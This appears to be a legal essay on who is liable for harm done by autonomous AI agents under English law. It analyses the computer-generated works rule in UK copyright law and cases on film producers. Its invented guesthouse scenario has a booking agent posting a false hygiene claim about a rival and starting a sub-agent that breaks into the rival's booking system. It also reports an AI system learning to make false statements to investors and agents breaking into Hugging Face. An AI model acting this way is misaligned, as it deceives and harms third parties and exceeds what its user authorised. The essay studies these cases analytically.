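# Who Is Responsible for What an Autonomous AI Agent Does: Tracing Its Actions Back to Those Who Set It in Motion

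## AI agents, the people behind them and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as browsing websites, writing code, sending messages and paying for things. Because the person who sets the goal does not choose the actions, an agent can do things that nobody asked for or expected, and some of them do harm. Responsibility for that harm is a question for several areas of law and for moral philosophy. English law has no general statute on the subject, so judges would mainly apply the ordinary rules of contract and negligence. An older provision of UK copyright law credits an output without a human author to the person who made the arrangements necessary for it, which raises the question of whether the same approach could determine who is responsible for harm.

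Such agents are now consumer products. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The same day, the CMA (2026), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, confirmed that consumer protection law applies to Muse and said it expected similar products to launch within months.

### From instruction to result

An agent's core consists of one or more AI models, often large language models, and "scaffolding", the ordinary software that carries data into and out of them. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from the DRCF, the forum in which four UK regulators coordinate their digital work, lists three capabilities of this core: planning, using other software as tools, and remembering earlier steps and their results. The agent uses these capabilities in a loop. The model receives the goal, drafts a plan and selects an action, such as searching the web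 or filling in a form. The scaffolding carries out the action, the result goes into memory, and the model selects the next action.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps (pick a place, find a room, keep to the budget), then books the flights and hotel through a web browser and prepares an itinerary. The person gives one instruction, and after that the model responds to a situation that its own earlier steps helped create. By the five-hundredth step, the original instruction may be a small part of what the model is working from.

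Agents also start other agents. A supervisor agent for travel might wait for one sub-agent to book the accommodation before assigning the flights to another. The DRCF cites the example of the insurer Allianz, which uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled food. A sub-agent may receive instructions written entirely by software.

How much an agent does before a person checks its work is a design choice. The DRCF describes five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what the person asks, and an "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves the person to approve them. An "operator" runs a bounded workflow, such as an expense claim, once the person authorises it. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work itself and needs approval only for high-impact decisions, while an "autonomous actor" makes decisions and manages resources with little human help. In March 2026 the regulators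 placed most deployed systems at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two largely theoretical. Deployed systems have since moved up the scale. A long-horizon agent takes many steps over hours or days without a person approving each one. Approval steps, spending limits, activity logs and an off switch can all help keep it under control, and somebody decides whether to include them.

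### Developer, deployer and user

The developer trains the underlying model. The deployer builds that model into a product or service, or uses it within an organisation. The user gives the agent its task. One firm can fill several of these roles, and real supply chains have more than three members. The Law Commission separates seven stages, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system in use, and notes that a different company in a different country may handle each one.

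The people closest to a victim often have less influence over the system than people further away. In the Commission's example of a medical diagnosis system, the healthcare provider can stop using the system at any moment but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data may have heavily influenced the results without ever meeting a patient. The DRCF refers to a "many hands problem", in which accountability is split among model providers, system providers and deployers.

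These parties can agree by contract which of them bears a loss, though not always on equal terms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and worse placed to spot the risks. Someone who has signed none of these contracts generally has to find another legal basis for a claim.

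### The guesthouse case

The following case is invented. The owner of a guesthouse has empty rooms in August and tells a booking agent to fill them. Harbour Ltd, the deployer, sells the agent, which runs on a model that Norr Labs developed. The owner sends no further word. Over four days and 900 steps the agent does three things that she never mentioned:

- (a) It writes and publishes a brochure for the guesthouse.
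- (b) It posts a false claim that a rival guesthouse failed a hygiene inspection.
- (c) It starts a sub-agent, which enters the rival's booking system without permission and cancels reservations.

The brochure is the sort of thing she might have ordered. The hygiene claim serves her goal, but by means she might have forbidden if she had thought of them. The break-in is even further from what she might have ordered, since she may not know that the sub-agent existed. Such a break-in is plausible, because in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

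### Four questions in one

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things here, and an answer to one does not fix the others.

The brochure raises the question of who owns an output. If another hotel copies the brochure, only the copyright holder can object, and the obvious candidates are the hotel's owner, Harbour and Norr Labs. The question doesn't imply that anyone is at fault, and it matters only for outputs that somebody would want to own.

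The rival will want to know whose act the hygiene claim was. Lawyers have long had rules for treating one person's words as another's, because a company can speak only through people. How far those rules apply to software is unsettled. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that no English authority yet treats an AI tool as able to make a statement on someone's behalf for the purposes of negligent misstatement, although a Canadian court has held an airline liable for what its website chatbot told a customer. The post about the rival might count as the guesthouse owner's statement, Harbour's or nobody's.

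Who must pay compensation is a separate question. A stranger who has been harmed would usually claim in negligence, the wrong of causing harm through carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused the harm. Proving causation involves three tests: whether the careless conduct made a difference (factual causation), whether a later act broke the link (an intervening act), and whether the kind of harm was reasonably foreseeable (remoteness). But someone who is not at fault may still have to pay. *AI liability*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could have to compensate a patient for a fault in the tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

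Blame depends on what a person knew, intended or carelessly ignored. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind in the people involved, and nothing in an AI system can substitute for it. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors unchecked. The system learns that false statements bring in more money and starts making them. Even assuming that the company "made" the statements, a prosecutor would still have to show that it knew of them or recklessly took the risk, and the Commission expects both to be difficult.

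Who owns the brochure? Whose statement was the hygiene claim, and who must compensate the rival for it? The rival will also ask who pays for the cancelled reservations, and the police will ask whom to charge for them, which is not obviously the same person.

### Why the agent cannot be the answer

Even when an AI agent has carried out an action, it cannot be held legally responsible under English law, because AI systems have no legal personality. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, which commonly includes owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued. The word "agent" is also misleading, because in law an agent is a person with authority to act for somebody else.

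Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another has committed, and employers are liable in this way for many of their employees' wrongs. If a human clerk had cancelled the rival's reservations, the clerk would have committed a wrong, and the employer might be liable for it. Software cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains.

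Parliament could change this by making some AI systems legal persons. Companies already are, and so in some form are certain temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The Law Commission lists several arguments for the change. Legal personality might fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from the consequences, and give the systems a reason to avoid being sued. However, developers could use their systems as "liability shields", and a claim against a system would be worthless unless it had money of its own. The objection about money looks stronger. The rival guesthouse would gain nothing from a judgment against a booking agent with no money, and if a statute required someone to fund the agent, the question would again be which of the people behind it should pay. The Commission doubts that current systems are advanced enough to justify the step, but expects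 the option to attract more attention as they improve.

In a paper discussed in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both AI personality and the view of AI as "mere tools". They want a closer analysis of how machines behave, with human beings or companies still liable. That seems the right starting point for the guesthouse case, where the software selected both the target and the method.

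If no person or company meets the conditions for liability, the victim bears the loss. The Law Commission calls this a "liability gap" and adds that such gaps are not unique to AI, since people harm one another every day without anyone having to pay. A gap is a defect only where someone should have to pay, given the purposes of liability. Philosophers use a related term, "responsibility gap", for a harm that seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for being blamed.

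### The UKJT statement

The *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026, gives the fullest account of how existing English law would handle these problems. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce as a LawtechUK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and senior civil judge of England and Wales, chairs the taskforce. Six barristers under Matthew Lavy KC drafted the statement, and LawtechUK records that they consulted a wider group of academics and practitioners.

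The 130-page statement does not bind any court, and Mills & Reeve, another law firm, quote the taskforce's own warning that it "is not intended to be legal advice". English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes, so this one is a reasonable guess at where a judge would begin. The drafters accept that the courts do not appear to have applied negligence to an AI failure so far, so they reason by analogy from other kinds of case. They also kept to the law as it stands, and Lavy told the Law Gazette that they "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be".

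The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer report that in the January 2026 consultation draft, "autonomous" meant able to generate outputs that nobody had determined or programmed in advance. The UKJT explains this as an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited control for the user. The definition is based on behaviour, so it would still apply if the underlying technique changed. It is also very wide, since a chatbot that answers a single question can meet it as fully as an agent that works for four days.

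The drafters do discuss agents, and A&O Shearman highlight their concession that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law. Pinsent Masons take from the same document that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Both can be true, because greater autonomy takes control away from the user, which is a reason to hold the developer liable, but also makes any particular act harder to foresee, which is a reason not to. Lavy himself plays down the difficulty, arguing that in most real examples somebody has decided to use AI and that use causes the harm. The guesthouse owner did decide to use an agent, but it is hard to say whether her responsibility for that decision extends to a break-in she never contemplated.

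The statement covers only private law, and only harm that nobody set out to cause. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, lists the other exclusions: intellectual property, data protection, competition claims, public authorities' use of AI, the formation of contracts by AI, and the economic torts, which include deliberately inducing someone to break a contract. The statement covers the hygiene claim, because it deals with defamation. For the break-in, it covers a negligence claim but not any criminal charge. It does not cover ownership of the brochure, but Parliament made a rule for that in 1988.

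## The UK copyright rule on computer-generated works

Whoever writes a brochure normally owns the copyright in it, unless they wrote it as an employee. No person wrote the guesthouse brochure, since the owner asked only for full rooms and software chose the words and pictures. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of a "literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work which is computer-generated". Under section 178, a work is computer-generated if a computer produces it "in circumstances such that there is no human author".

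### The wording

Section 9(3) applies only if no human created the work, because in ordinary copyright law the author is the person who creates it. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts computer-generated works with "AI-assisted" ones, such as a photograph that the photographer edits with an AI tool. The photographer made the creative choices and remains the author. The guesthouse owner would also be the author if she had drafted the text herself and told the agent to lay it out. The Act sets no fixed threshold for human input, and lawyers could argue either way about a long and detailed prompt. But she gave only one instruction, which did not mention a brochure, so the brochure falls well on the computer-generated side.

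The phrase "shall be taken to be" creates a legal fiction in which the law treats the arranger as the author even though the arranger did not create the work. The subsection does not require the arranger to have intended the particular work, foreseen it or even looked at it. The owner could in principle be the author of a brochure that she first sees when a guest brings it to reception. This makes the rule a tempting model for assigning responsibility for harm, because the hard cases about harm also involve results that nobody intended.

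"Person" includes a company, as it generally does in Acts of Parliament, so Harbour and Norr Labs are possible authors. The booking agent cannot be an author because it has no legal personality.

The Act does not define "arrangements". In everyday English the word suggests organising, such as hiring people, getting equipment and paying for things. "Necessary" excludes help that made no difference, but it excludes little else, since the brochure also needed electricity and an internet connection. The words "for the creation of the work" are more useful, because they tie the arrangements to a particular work and not to computing in general. "Undertaken" suggests taking on a job but not necessarily doing it, so a person can undertake arrangements and leave somebody else to carry them out.

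The arranger gets less protection than an ordinary author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the making of the work, rather than the author's life plus 70 years. As Goold (2021) points out in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, the arranger also gets only economic rights, such as control over copying. Moral rights, which let an author demand credit and object to a mutilated version, do not apply. That seems sensible, since moral rights protect a creator's personal connection to a work and the arranger may have none.

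### Why Parliament enacted it

Before 1988, English judges could treat computers as tools. In *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), a newspaper ran a prize competition in which readers compared their cards with grids of letters printed in the paper. A programmer had used a computer to produce the grids. Another publisher copied the grids and argued that no copyright existed in them because they had no human author. Mr Justice Whitford held that the programmer was the author, and compared the publisher's argument to saying that a pen is the author of whatever someone writes with it.

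This approach works as long as somebody has decided, at least in outline, what the tool should produce. Goold traces the question through a 1977 committee report and a 1981 consultation paper to a 1986 white paper, which listed three possible authors: the program's creator, the source of the data, and the person running the computer. In the white paper, the government concluded that the lack of a special rule caused no practical problems. It thought courts should look for whoever had supplied "the essential skill and labour", and that if nobody had, there should be no copyright.

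Parliament did the opposite two years later. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), an article based on archival research, attributes the change to lobbying. The lobbyists feared that the existing 1956 Act protected a computer's output only if a human author had directly controlled both its conception and its execution. They asked for protection similar to that for sound recordings and films. This helps explain the rule's wording, because section 9(2) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, as first passed, defined the author of a film or sound recording in almost identical terms.

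Lord Young, the minister responsible, told Parliament that this was the first copyright law in the world to tackle "the advent of artificial intelligence". He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems with confidence. The drafters also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a problem. These were valuable, but none clearly had copyright protection. Parliament was therefore choosing whom to reward for investment, which is different from deciding whose act a machine's output is.

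### The pool game

When Goold wrote, only one English case had interpreted section 9(3): *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors*, decided by Mr Justice Kitchin (2006). Nova claimed that two arcade games, Mazooma's Jackpot Pool and Bell-Fruit's Trick Shot, infringed its copyright in Pocket Money, a coin-operated pool game designed by one of its directors, David Jones. In Pocket Money, the player turned a knob to swing the cue around the white ball and pressed a button to shoot while a power meter rose and fell. To succeed, Nova had to identify a copyright work that the defendants had copied. It relied partly on the frames, the still images shown in succession to create the moving picture on the screen.

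Jones had drawn the parts of these images separately and stored them as files, including pictures of the cue in many positions. During play, his program selected the pictures of the balls and cue that fitted the state of the game and laid them over the picture of the table. A rapid series of these frames made the cue appear to move. The player's choices affected which frames appeared and in what order.

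Kitchin held that the frames were artistic works and that Jones was their author, without having to decide whether Jones or the program had created them. Jones was the author in the ordinary way if he had created them, and under section 9(3) if the program had. Section 9(3) would apply to him because he had undertaken the necessary arrangements by devising the look of each element and the rules and logic for generating each frame, and by writing the program.

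Kitchin then considered the player, who decided where the cue pointed and how hard it struck. The player had contributed no skill or labour "of an artistic kind", which ruled out ordinary authorship, and had not undertaken any of the arrangements. "All he has done is to play the game," Kitchin wrote. Goold combines these two points and takes the case to mean that the arranger is whoever contributes artistic skill. The judgment reads more naturally as giving two separate reasons. On Goold's reading, section 9(3) would add little, since a person who contributes enough artistic skill is already an ordinary author.

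The decision is weak support for a general rule. No player was claiming the copyright, and Kitchin assumed for this part of his analysis that Jones had done all the creative work. Nova also lost the case despite Kitchin's view on authorship, and the Court of Appeal upheld the High Court's ruling in 2007. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the court reasoned that a competitor may imitate the general ideas of a game if it copies neither the code nor the graphics. Kitchin's reasoning also suits a designer who drew every component of the output and wrote the rules for combining them, whereas the developer of a language model has done neither for any particular brochure.

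### What film and music producers had to do

Kitchin gave no weight to the fact that a player who puts in £1 and presses the button has, in a sense, started and paid for the frames that follow. Judges in film and music cases, applying nearly the same words, have given a good deal of weight to starting and paying for a project. Since an amendment in 1996, a film has had two authors, the producer and the principal director, and section 178 defines the producer as the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for making the film or recording. In *Slater v Wimmer*, Judge Birss (2012) reviewed several of the earlier decisions before applying the definition.

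In *Century Communications v Mayfair Entertainment* (1993), a Hong Kong company funded a film that a Chinese company helped to shoot in China. The Chinese company controlled all the work there and engaged the director and the actors. But Sir Mervyn Davies held that the Hong Kong company had undertaken the arrangements and the Chinese company had only helped, because the film would never have existed if the Hong Kong company had not initiated it, organised the necessary activity and paid for it. He also took into account work done before and after the shoot.

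*A&M Records v Video Collection* (1995) goes further. The ice skaters Torvill and Dean wanted music to skate to and to sell to the public. They told a man whom Birss calls P, who found R, who agreed to produce the recording for a fee. R paid for the musical arrangements, booked the studio, engaged 51 musicians and a sound engineer, and paid all the expenses. R's work seems a clear case of making arrangements, but the judge, again Sir Mervyn Davies, decided that P had undertaken them. P had sought out R and commissioned the whole job for a known purpose, and R was carrying it out in the hope of a profit.

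Mr Justice Warner held in *Beggars Banquet v Carlton Television* (1993) that the arrangements for making a film include providing the finance. He thought it "eminently arguable" that the person who made the arrangements was the one directly responsible for the production costs, and not a bank that had lent the money. He did not have to settle the point because he was ruling only on a temporary injunction.

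In *Bamgboye v Reed* (2002), a dispute among people who had recorded dance tracks together, Hazel Williamson QC asked, in effect, who had got the recording made, and called this a matter of fact and degree. For the music itself, she asked who had created it. According to 5RB's *Bamgboye v Reed & Others*, a case summary from a barristers' chambers, she found that the claimant had contributed half of the drum track and a third of the work overall, and so owned a third of the copyright. Creative contributions can be divided into shares in this way, but asking who got something made tends to lead to one person, even when several did essential work.

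The fullest example is *Slater v Wimmer* itself. The financier Per Wimmer wanted footage of his skydive over Mount Everest. He took along a cameraman, Stephen Slater, paying his travel costs but no fee. They had no written contract and later fell out over who owned the footage. Birss found that Slater was the principal director because he alone chose what to film, where to point the camera and how to set it.

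Birss considered five candidates and concluded that the producer was Wimmer. The company that organised the skydive had not organised the filming. A media company had lent video equipment and a film-maker had recommended Slater, but neither had contracted to take on the project. Slater had held the camera, but he was there only because Wimmer had decided to have the event filmed. Wimmer had also engaged a second cameraman, a stills photographer and a cinematographer, and had arranged for the equipment. Birss wrote that Wimmer was "not merely the banker", because "the project was his project". Slater and Wimmer therefore owned the copyright jointly, and each had infringed it by using the footage without the other's permission.

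Birss took from the earlier cases the principle that a court looking for the producer must not go "too far up the chain" and lose touch with the actual work of arranging the film. He also considered whether the footage might have no producer and thought that would be wrong, which suggests that judges using this definition expect to find one.

The courts have given weight to starting the project, organising it and paying for it. In *Century* and *Slater* one party had done all three, so the judges did not need to rank them. In *A&M Records*, R did most of the organising and paid the immediate costs, but still lost to the person who had commissioned him. That suggests that starting the project matters most, at least where the person who started it also has a definite product in mind. One decision is not much evidence for a ranking, though, and Birss himself called the question "highly fact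 sensitive".

These cases are an imperfect guide to section 9(3), because film law now has a separate role for the person with creative control, the director, whereas a computer-generated work has only its arranger. Kitchin did not discuss the producer cases in his passage on section 9(3), and Birss did not discuss the pool game. Kitchin credited the man who built the system, while the courts in the producer cases credited the person who had the particular work made. The government leans towards the second approach. It thinks the author of a general-purpose AI system's output will usually be whoever entered the prompt.

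### A work that must be original but has no author

A deeper problem with section 9(3) is that the same Act protects a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work only if it is original. The government cites the Court of Appeal's decision in *THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2023) for the current test, under which a work is original if it is its author's own intellectual creation. This means it must express the author's creative choices and personality. A computer-generated work by definition has no human author whose choices it could express.

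Goold argues that the rule contradicts itself. A computer-generated work must be original to be protected, and originality requires a human author, but a work with a human author is not computer-generated. He argues that this contradiction has existed since 1988, because the older British test of originality, based on the author's skill, labour and judgment, also implied a human author.

Goold rejects two ways around this problem. First, a court could redefine "original" for these works as "not copied". He objects that the Act already uses a "not copied" standard for films and sound recordings, and treats it as different from originality. Second, a court could decide that section 9(3) creates a separate right with no originality requirement, as the lobbyists had wanted. But the subsection refers to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and Parliament did not add a new category to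 the Act's list of protected works. Goold concludes that the rule is either redundant or an unjustified extension of copyright to material that should be free for anyone to use.

The UK Government accepts that there appears to be a contradiction, but thinks a court is unlikely to hold that the rule can never apply, because Parliament clearly intended it to have some effect. This is persuasive, since judges usually look for another reading when one makes no sense of a provision. The government concedes, however, that without case law it is unclear which computer-generated works would qualify. A "not copied" test looks like the easiest way to resolve this, even if Goold is right that it strains the language. The brochure would probably qualify under that test, but on a strict reading of *THJ* it would not, and anyone could reprint it.

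Section 9(3) also covers fewer works the more often courts find a human author under the ordinary rules of authorship. *Time to repeal section 9(3)* reports that courts have been willing to do so even for highly automated outputs, contrary to what the lobbyists of the 1980s feared, and concludes that Parliament could repeal the section without causing much uncertainty. That may be true of software whose user or programmer has shaped the result, but it is less obviously true of an agent that decides by itself to write something.

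### The proposal to remove the rule

In an earlier consultation, the government asked whether the rule struck the right balance between rewarding investment and encouraging creativity, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's Public Consultation on AI and IP Computer Generated Works Part 1* (2022) describes. It left the law unchanged. A wider consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, asked whether to keep, clarify or remove the rule. The government preferred to remove it unless good evidence emerged that it was beneficial.

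The consultation drew 11,520 responses, but fewer than half of respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works. Of those who answered them in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection. Many worried that machine-made material would flood the market and compete with human work. On a separate question, 87% of those who answered thought the law would benefit from greater clarity. Few AI companies had detailed views, and OpenAI said that removing the protection would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in what its models generate.

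The 78% is weak evidence of the rule's value because most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many followed template letters. The AI companies' indifference is stronger evidence, since they are the investors whom Lord Young wanted to encourage. But among the third or so of respondents who answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisation, 41% expected a negative effect. Their most common explanation was that removal would cause confusion.

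In its March 2026 report the government proposed to remove the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", while continuing to monitor how people use it. It had found "minimal evidence" that anyone actively relied on the protection or that it affected creativity. This is weaker support for removal than it sounds, because UK copyright arises automatically, without registration, and a business could depend on the rule for years without leaving any record of it. The economic argument is stronger, because computer-generated works were difficult and expensive to produce in the 1980s and are now cheap, so it is hard to see why anybody would need the promise of a monopoly to produce them. The United States and China have no equivalent rule and attract more AI investment than the UK. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, which their courts have barely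 tested.

The law firm Proskauer criticises the report for reassuring people about AI-assisted works, on which there was no serious dispute, while leaving open who owns what autonomous agents produce without meaningful human direction. If section 9(3) were removed, nobody would own the copyright in text and images without a human author, and the rival guesthouse could print the brochure with its own name on it.

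Section 9(3) applies unless and until legislation removes it. Even then, the Act would still apply the same idea to sound recordings and films, whose producer is the person who undertakes the necessary arrangements. The government expects AI-generated music and video to keep their protection in those categories.

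## Applying the arrangements test to an agent's actions

Norr Labs trained the model that wrote the guesthouse brochure, Harbour built the booking agent, and the owner told the agent to fill her rooms. All three can argue that they undertook the arrangements necessary for the brochure, and the case law on section 9(3) is too thin to settle which of them did. Anyone who wants to use the same test to decide who is responsible for harm needs it to identify one of these parties for a reason that still makes sense when the result is a break-in.

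### Who arranged the brochure

*Nova*, the pool game case, supports Norr Labs' claim. Kitchin credited Jones, who had built the system, and gave no credit to the person who operated it. Norr's model generated every word of the brochure, and training it took far more work than anything the owner did. Proskauer's *Q&A* (2026) also describes section 9(3) as a starting point for giving ownership to "someone in the development chain". But Jones had drawn the cue and balls and written rules for the frames of one particular game, whereas Norr did nothing specifically for this guesthouse and probably nothing specifically for brochures. If training a model were enough, Norr would own every unauthored text that anyone obtained from it, including advertising by Norr's competitors. Birss's warning about going too far up the chain applies to Norr more than to anyone else in the case.

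Harbour's claim depends on what it built. If it gave the agent a brochure template, rules for choosing photographs and an account with a printer, it devised the look of the brochure and the logic for producing it, which is close to what Jones did. If it supplied only a general-purpose agent with a web browser and a file editor, it looks more like R in *A&M Records*, who did the organising but lost to the man who commissioned him. Like R, Harbour provides a service for a fee and has no use for a guesthouse brochure itself.

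The owner started the process, pays for it and runs the business that the brochure advertises. The UK Government's 2026 report partly supports her, saying that the author "will usually be the person who inputted the prompt". The report cites no authority for this view, but the view fits the film and music cases, in which judges favoured whoever arranged for the particular work to be made.

It is harder to reconcile with *Nova*, where the player also supplied input but Kitchin held that the player had arranged nothing. One way to reconcile them is to consider how much of the output the input specified. Jones had already drawn every ball, so a player could only produce images that Jones had provided for. Someone who asks a language model for a two-page brochure about a six-room guesthouse, aimed at walkers, supplies a subject and an audience that the developer never considered.

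That reconciliation helps least when a prompt specifies almost nothing, which is when section 9(3) matters most. A prompt that specifies a great deal may make the prompter an ordinary author, in which case the section does not apply. A sparse prompt leaves the work computer-generated, but it also makes the prompter resemble the player. Neither the guesthouse owner, who wanted to fill rooms, nor the player, who wanted to play pool, gave any thought to pictures.

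Perhaps the three could share the copyright. Section 9(3) refers to "the person", but in English statutes the singular normally includes the plural. However, the Act defines a work of joint authorship as the product of collaboration, and it is hard to argue that Norr and the owner collaborated when neither has heard of the other. Sharing would also be inconvenient, as Slater and Wimmer discovered. The owner would gain little from a share if she needed an AI company's consent to reprint her own brochure. In practice, Harbour's terms of service would probably settle the point among the three, since whoever holds a copyright can transfer or license it.

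### When the agent makes the arrangements

The government's sentence describes one prompt and one output, but a long-horizon agent takes many steps. Suppose the logs show that on the second day the booking agent concluded that too few walkers knew about the guesthouse. It decided to produce a brochure, used the owner's card to license eight photographs, and started a sub-agent to write the text. It rejected the first draft, requested another, and placed an order with a printer.

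In the film cases, conduct like this made someone the producer, but here software decided that the work should exist, commissioned its parts and spent the money. The government's formula is also hard to apply, because the booking agent, not a person, gave the sub-agent the prompt that produced the text.

To treat the agent's purchases as the owner's arrangements, a court would first need a rule that an agent's acts count as its user's. An assistant who hires cameras for a film producer does not become the producer, because the legal relationship between the two people makes the assistant's acts count as the producer's. Software cannot enter into such a relationship. Section 9(3) contains no such attribution rule, so trying to derive one from it is circular, at least for works that the agent arranged by itself.

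Alternatively, the court could count only what people did. The owner stated the goal, connected her card and let the agent publish. Harbour enabled sub-agents and set the spending limit, and Norr trained the model to plan. These are real arrangements, but most were as necessary for the false hygiene claim as for the brochure, so the words "for the creation of the work" would hardly narrow the test.

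It is also possible that nobody undertook the necessary arrangements, in which case nobody owns the brochure. A judge might share Birss's reluctance to accept such a gap. Proskauer's Oliver Howley says applying section 9(3) to agentic systems takes "a bit of interpretive gymnastics", which seems fair.

The owner would still most likely be the author. The agent spent her money on promoting her business, and no other claimant did anything directed at this work, unless Harbour built brochure-making into its product. But she wins mainly because the other claims are weaker, which is an acceptable reason to give her a copyright that somebody might as well have, but would be a poor reason to make her pay for a break-in.

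### The argument from ownership to blame

The case for extending the rule to harm has three premises:

1. The law treats the arranger as the source of what a machine produces, even if the arranger neither intended nor foresaw it.
2. An agent's action is something that a machine produces.
3. Whoever counts as the source when the product is valuable should also count as the source when it is harmful.

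It would follow that the arranger must answer for the agent's harmful actions. This argument has some appeal because it would identify a responsible person for every act without anyone having to examine 900 steps of machine reasoning. It also matches an ordinary sense of fairness. If the owner claims the brochure as hers, it seems shabby for her to blame the software for the hygiene claim, which the same agent posted in pursuit of the same goal.

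The first premise overstates what Parliament did, because Parliament only created a fiction for the purposes of copyright. It has defined "author" quite differently where liability was at stake. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to some people who help to spread a defamatory statement but are not its author, editor or publisher. It defines the author as the statement's originator, and excludes anyone "who did not intend that his statement be published at all". The owner's intention doesn't affect whether she is the author of the brochure, but it could decide whether she is the author of the hygiene claim.

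In engineering terms, an agent's action is an output. The language model generates "cancel booking 4471" in the same way that it generates a sentence about sea views, and the scaffolding carries out that text as a command. But although a court can identify a copyright work by examining the work, it cannot identify a wrong by examining the command. The same cancellation is routine in the owner's booking system and unlawful in the rival's. The cancellation in the rival's system is a wrong because of its effect on somebody else and the lack of permission, and section 9(3) has no counterpart to either.

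The hygiene post is the best case for the argument, because it is a piece of writing as well as a harmful act. But even for writing, the law has never made liability follow ownership. The copyright in an employed journalist's article normally belongs to the newspaper, but a person whom the article defames can sue the journalist too. A reader who sends in a defamatory letter keeps the copyright, but the newspaper is liable for printing it. If the guesthouse owner sold the copyright in the hygiene post to someone else, nobody would think that the buyer had defamed the rival.

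A defender might appeal to the maxim that whoever takes a benefit should bear the burden, but English land law limits this rule to related burdens. In *Halsall v Brizell* (1957), the court held that householders on an estate could not use its private roads and sewers without contributing to their upkeep. In *Rhone v Stephens* (1994), the House of Lords insisted that the burden must be relevant to the exercise of the right, as paying for sewers is to using them. Paying for a break-in is not relevant in this way to owning a brochure, since the owner could enjoy the brochure fully if the break-in had never happened.

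Another difference is that copyright works best with a single holder, because everyone who wants to use the work needs to know whom to ask, while liability doesn't need to fall on one party. Suppose the cancelled reservations cost the rival £60,000 and a court finds the owner, Harbour and Norr all at fault. The rival can recover the full sum from any of them, though only once. Whoever pays can then ask the court to divide the loss, perhaps as £40,000 for Harbour, £15,000 for Norr and £5,000 for the owner. If only the owner were responsible under an arrangements test, she would bear the whole £60,000, and the two companies best able to restrict the agent would pay nothing.

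The test also lacks the limits that the law usually places on liability. Suppose one owner tells the agent to leave competitors alone and chooses its most cautious settings, while another tells it to stop at nothing. Section 9(3) would make each of them the author of her brochure. That is right for copyright, which does not depend on how careful the owner was. Applied to the break-in, the test would also treat them identically, regardless of whether either could have foreseen a break-in or whether any precaution would have prevented it. The law does sometimes impose liability without fault, but it does so for defined activities or defects, and the word "arrangements" does not define either.

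The breadth of the word "necessary" is mostly harmless in copyright, because courts applying the producer definition look for the person whose project it was and ignore minor contributors. For harm, the list of necessary contributors is just as long, and it includes the victim, since the agent could not have entered the rival's booking system if the rival had not put one online. But breaking into that system was nobody's project. If a court describes the project broadly, as filling the guesthouse, the owner is responsible for everything the agent did, whereas under a narrow description nobody is responsible for the break-in. The producer cases give no reason to prefer either description, because in all of them somebody wanted the thing that was made. This seems the most serious objection to the argument, because it removes the part of the test that picks out the responsible person from all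 the necessary contributors.

### Who answers for unlawful outputs

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible when an AI system's output is unlawful, so we can check whether burden follows benefit in practice. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of song lyrics by nine German writers in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I held that, under copyright law, the models had reproduced the lyrics both by memorising them and by delivering them to users, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025). The court essentially granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the writers' personality rights by attributing altered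 lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

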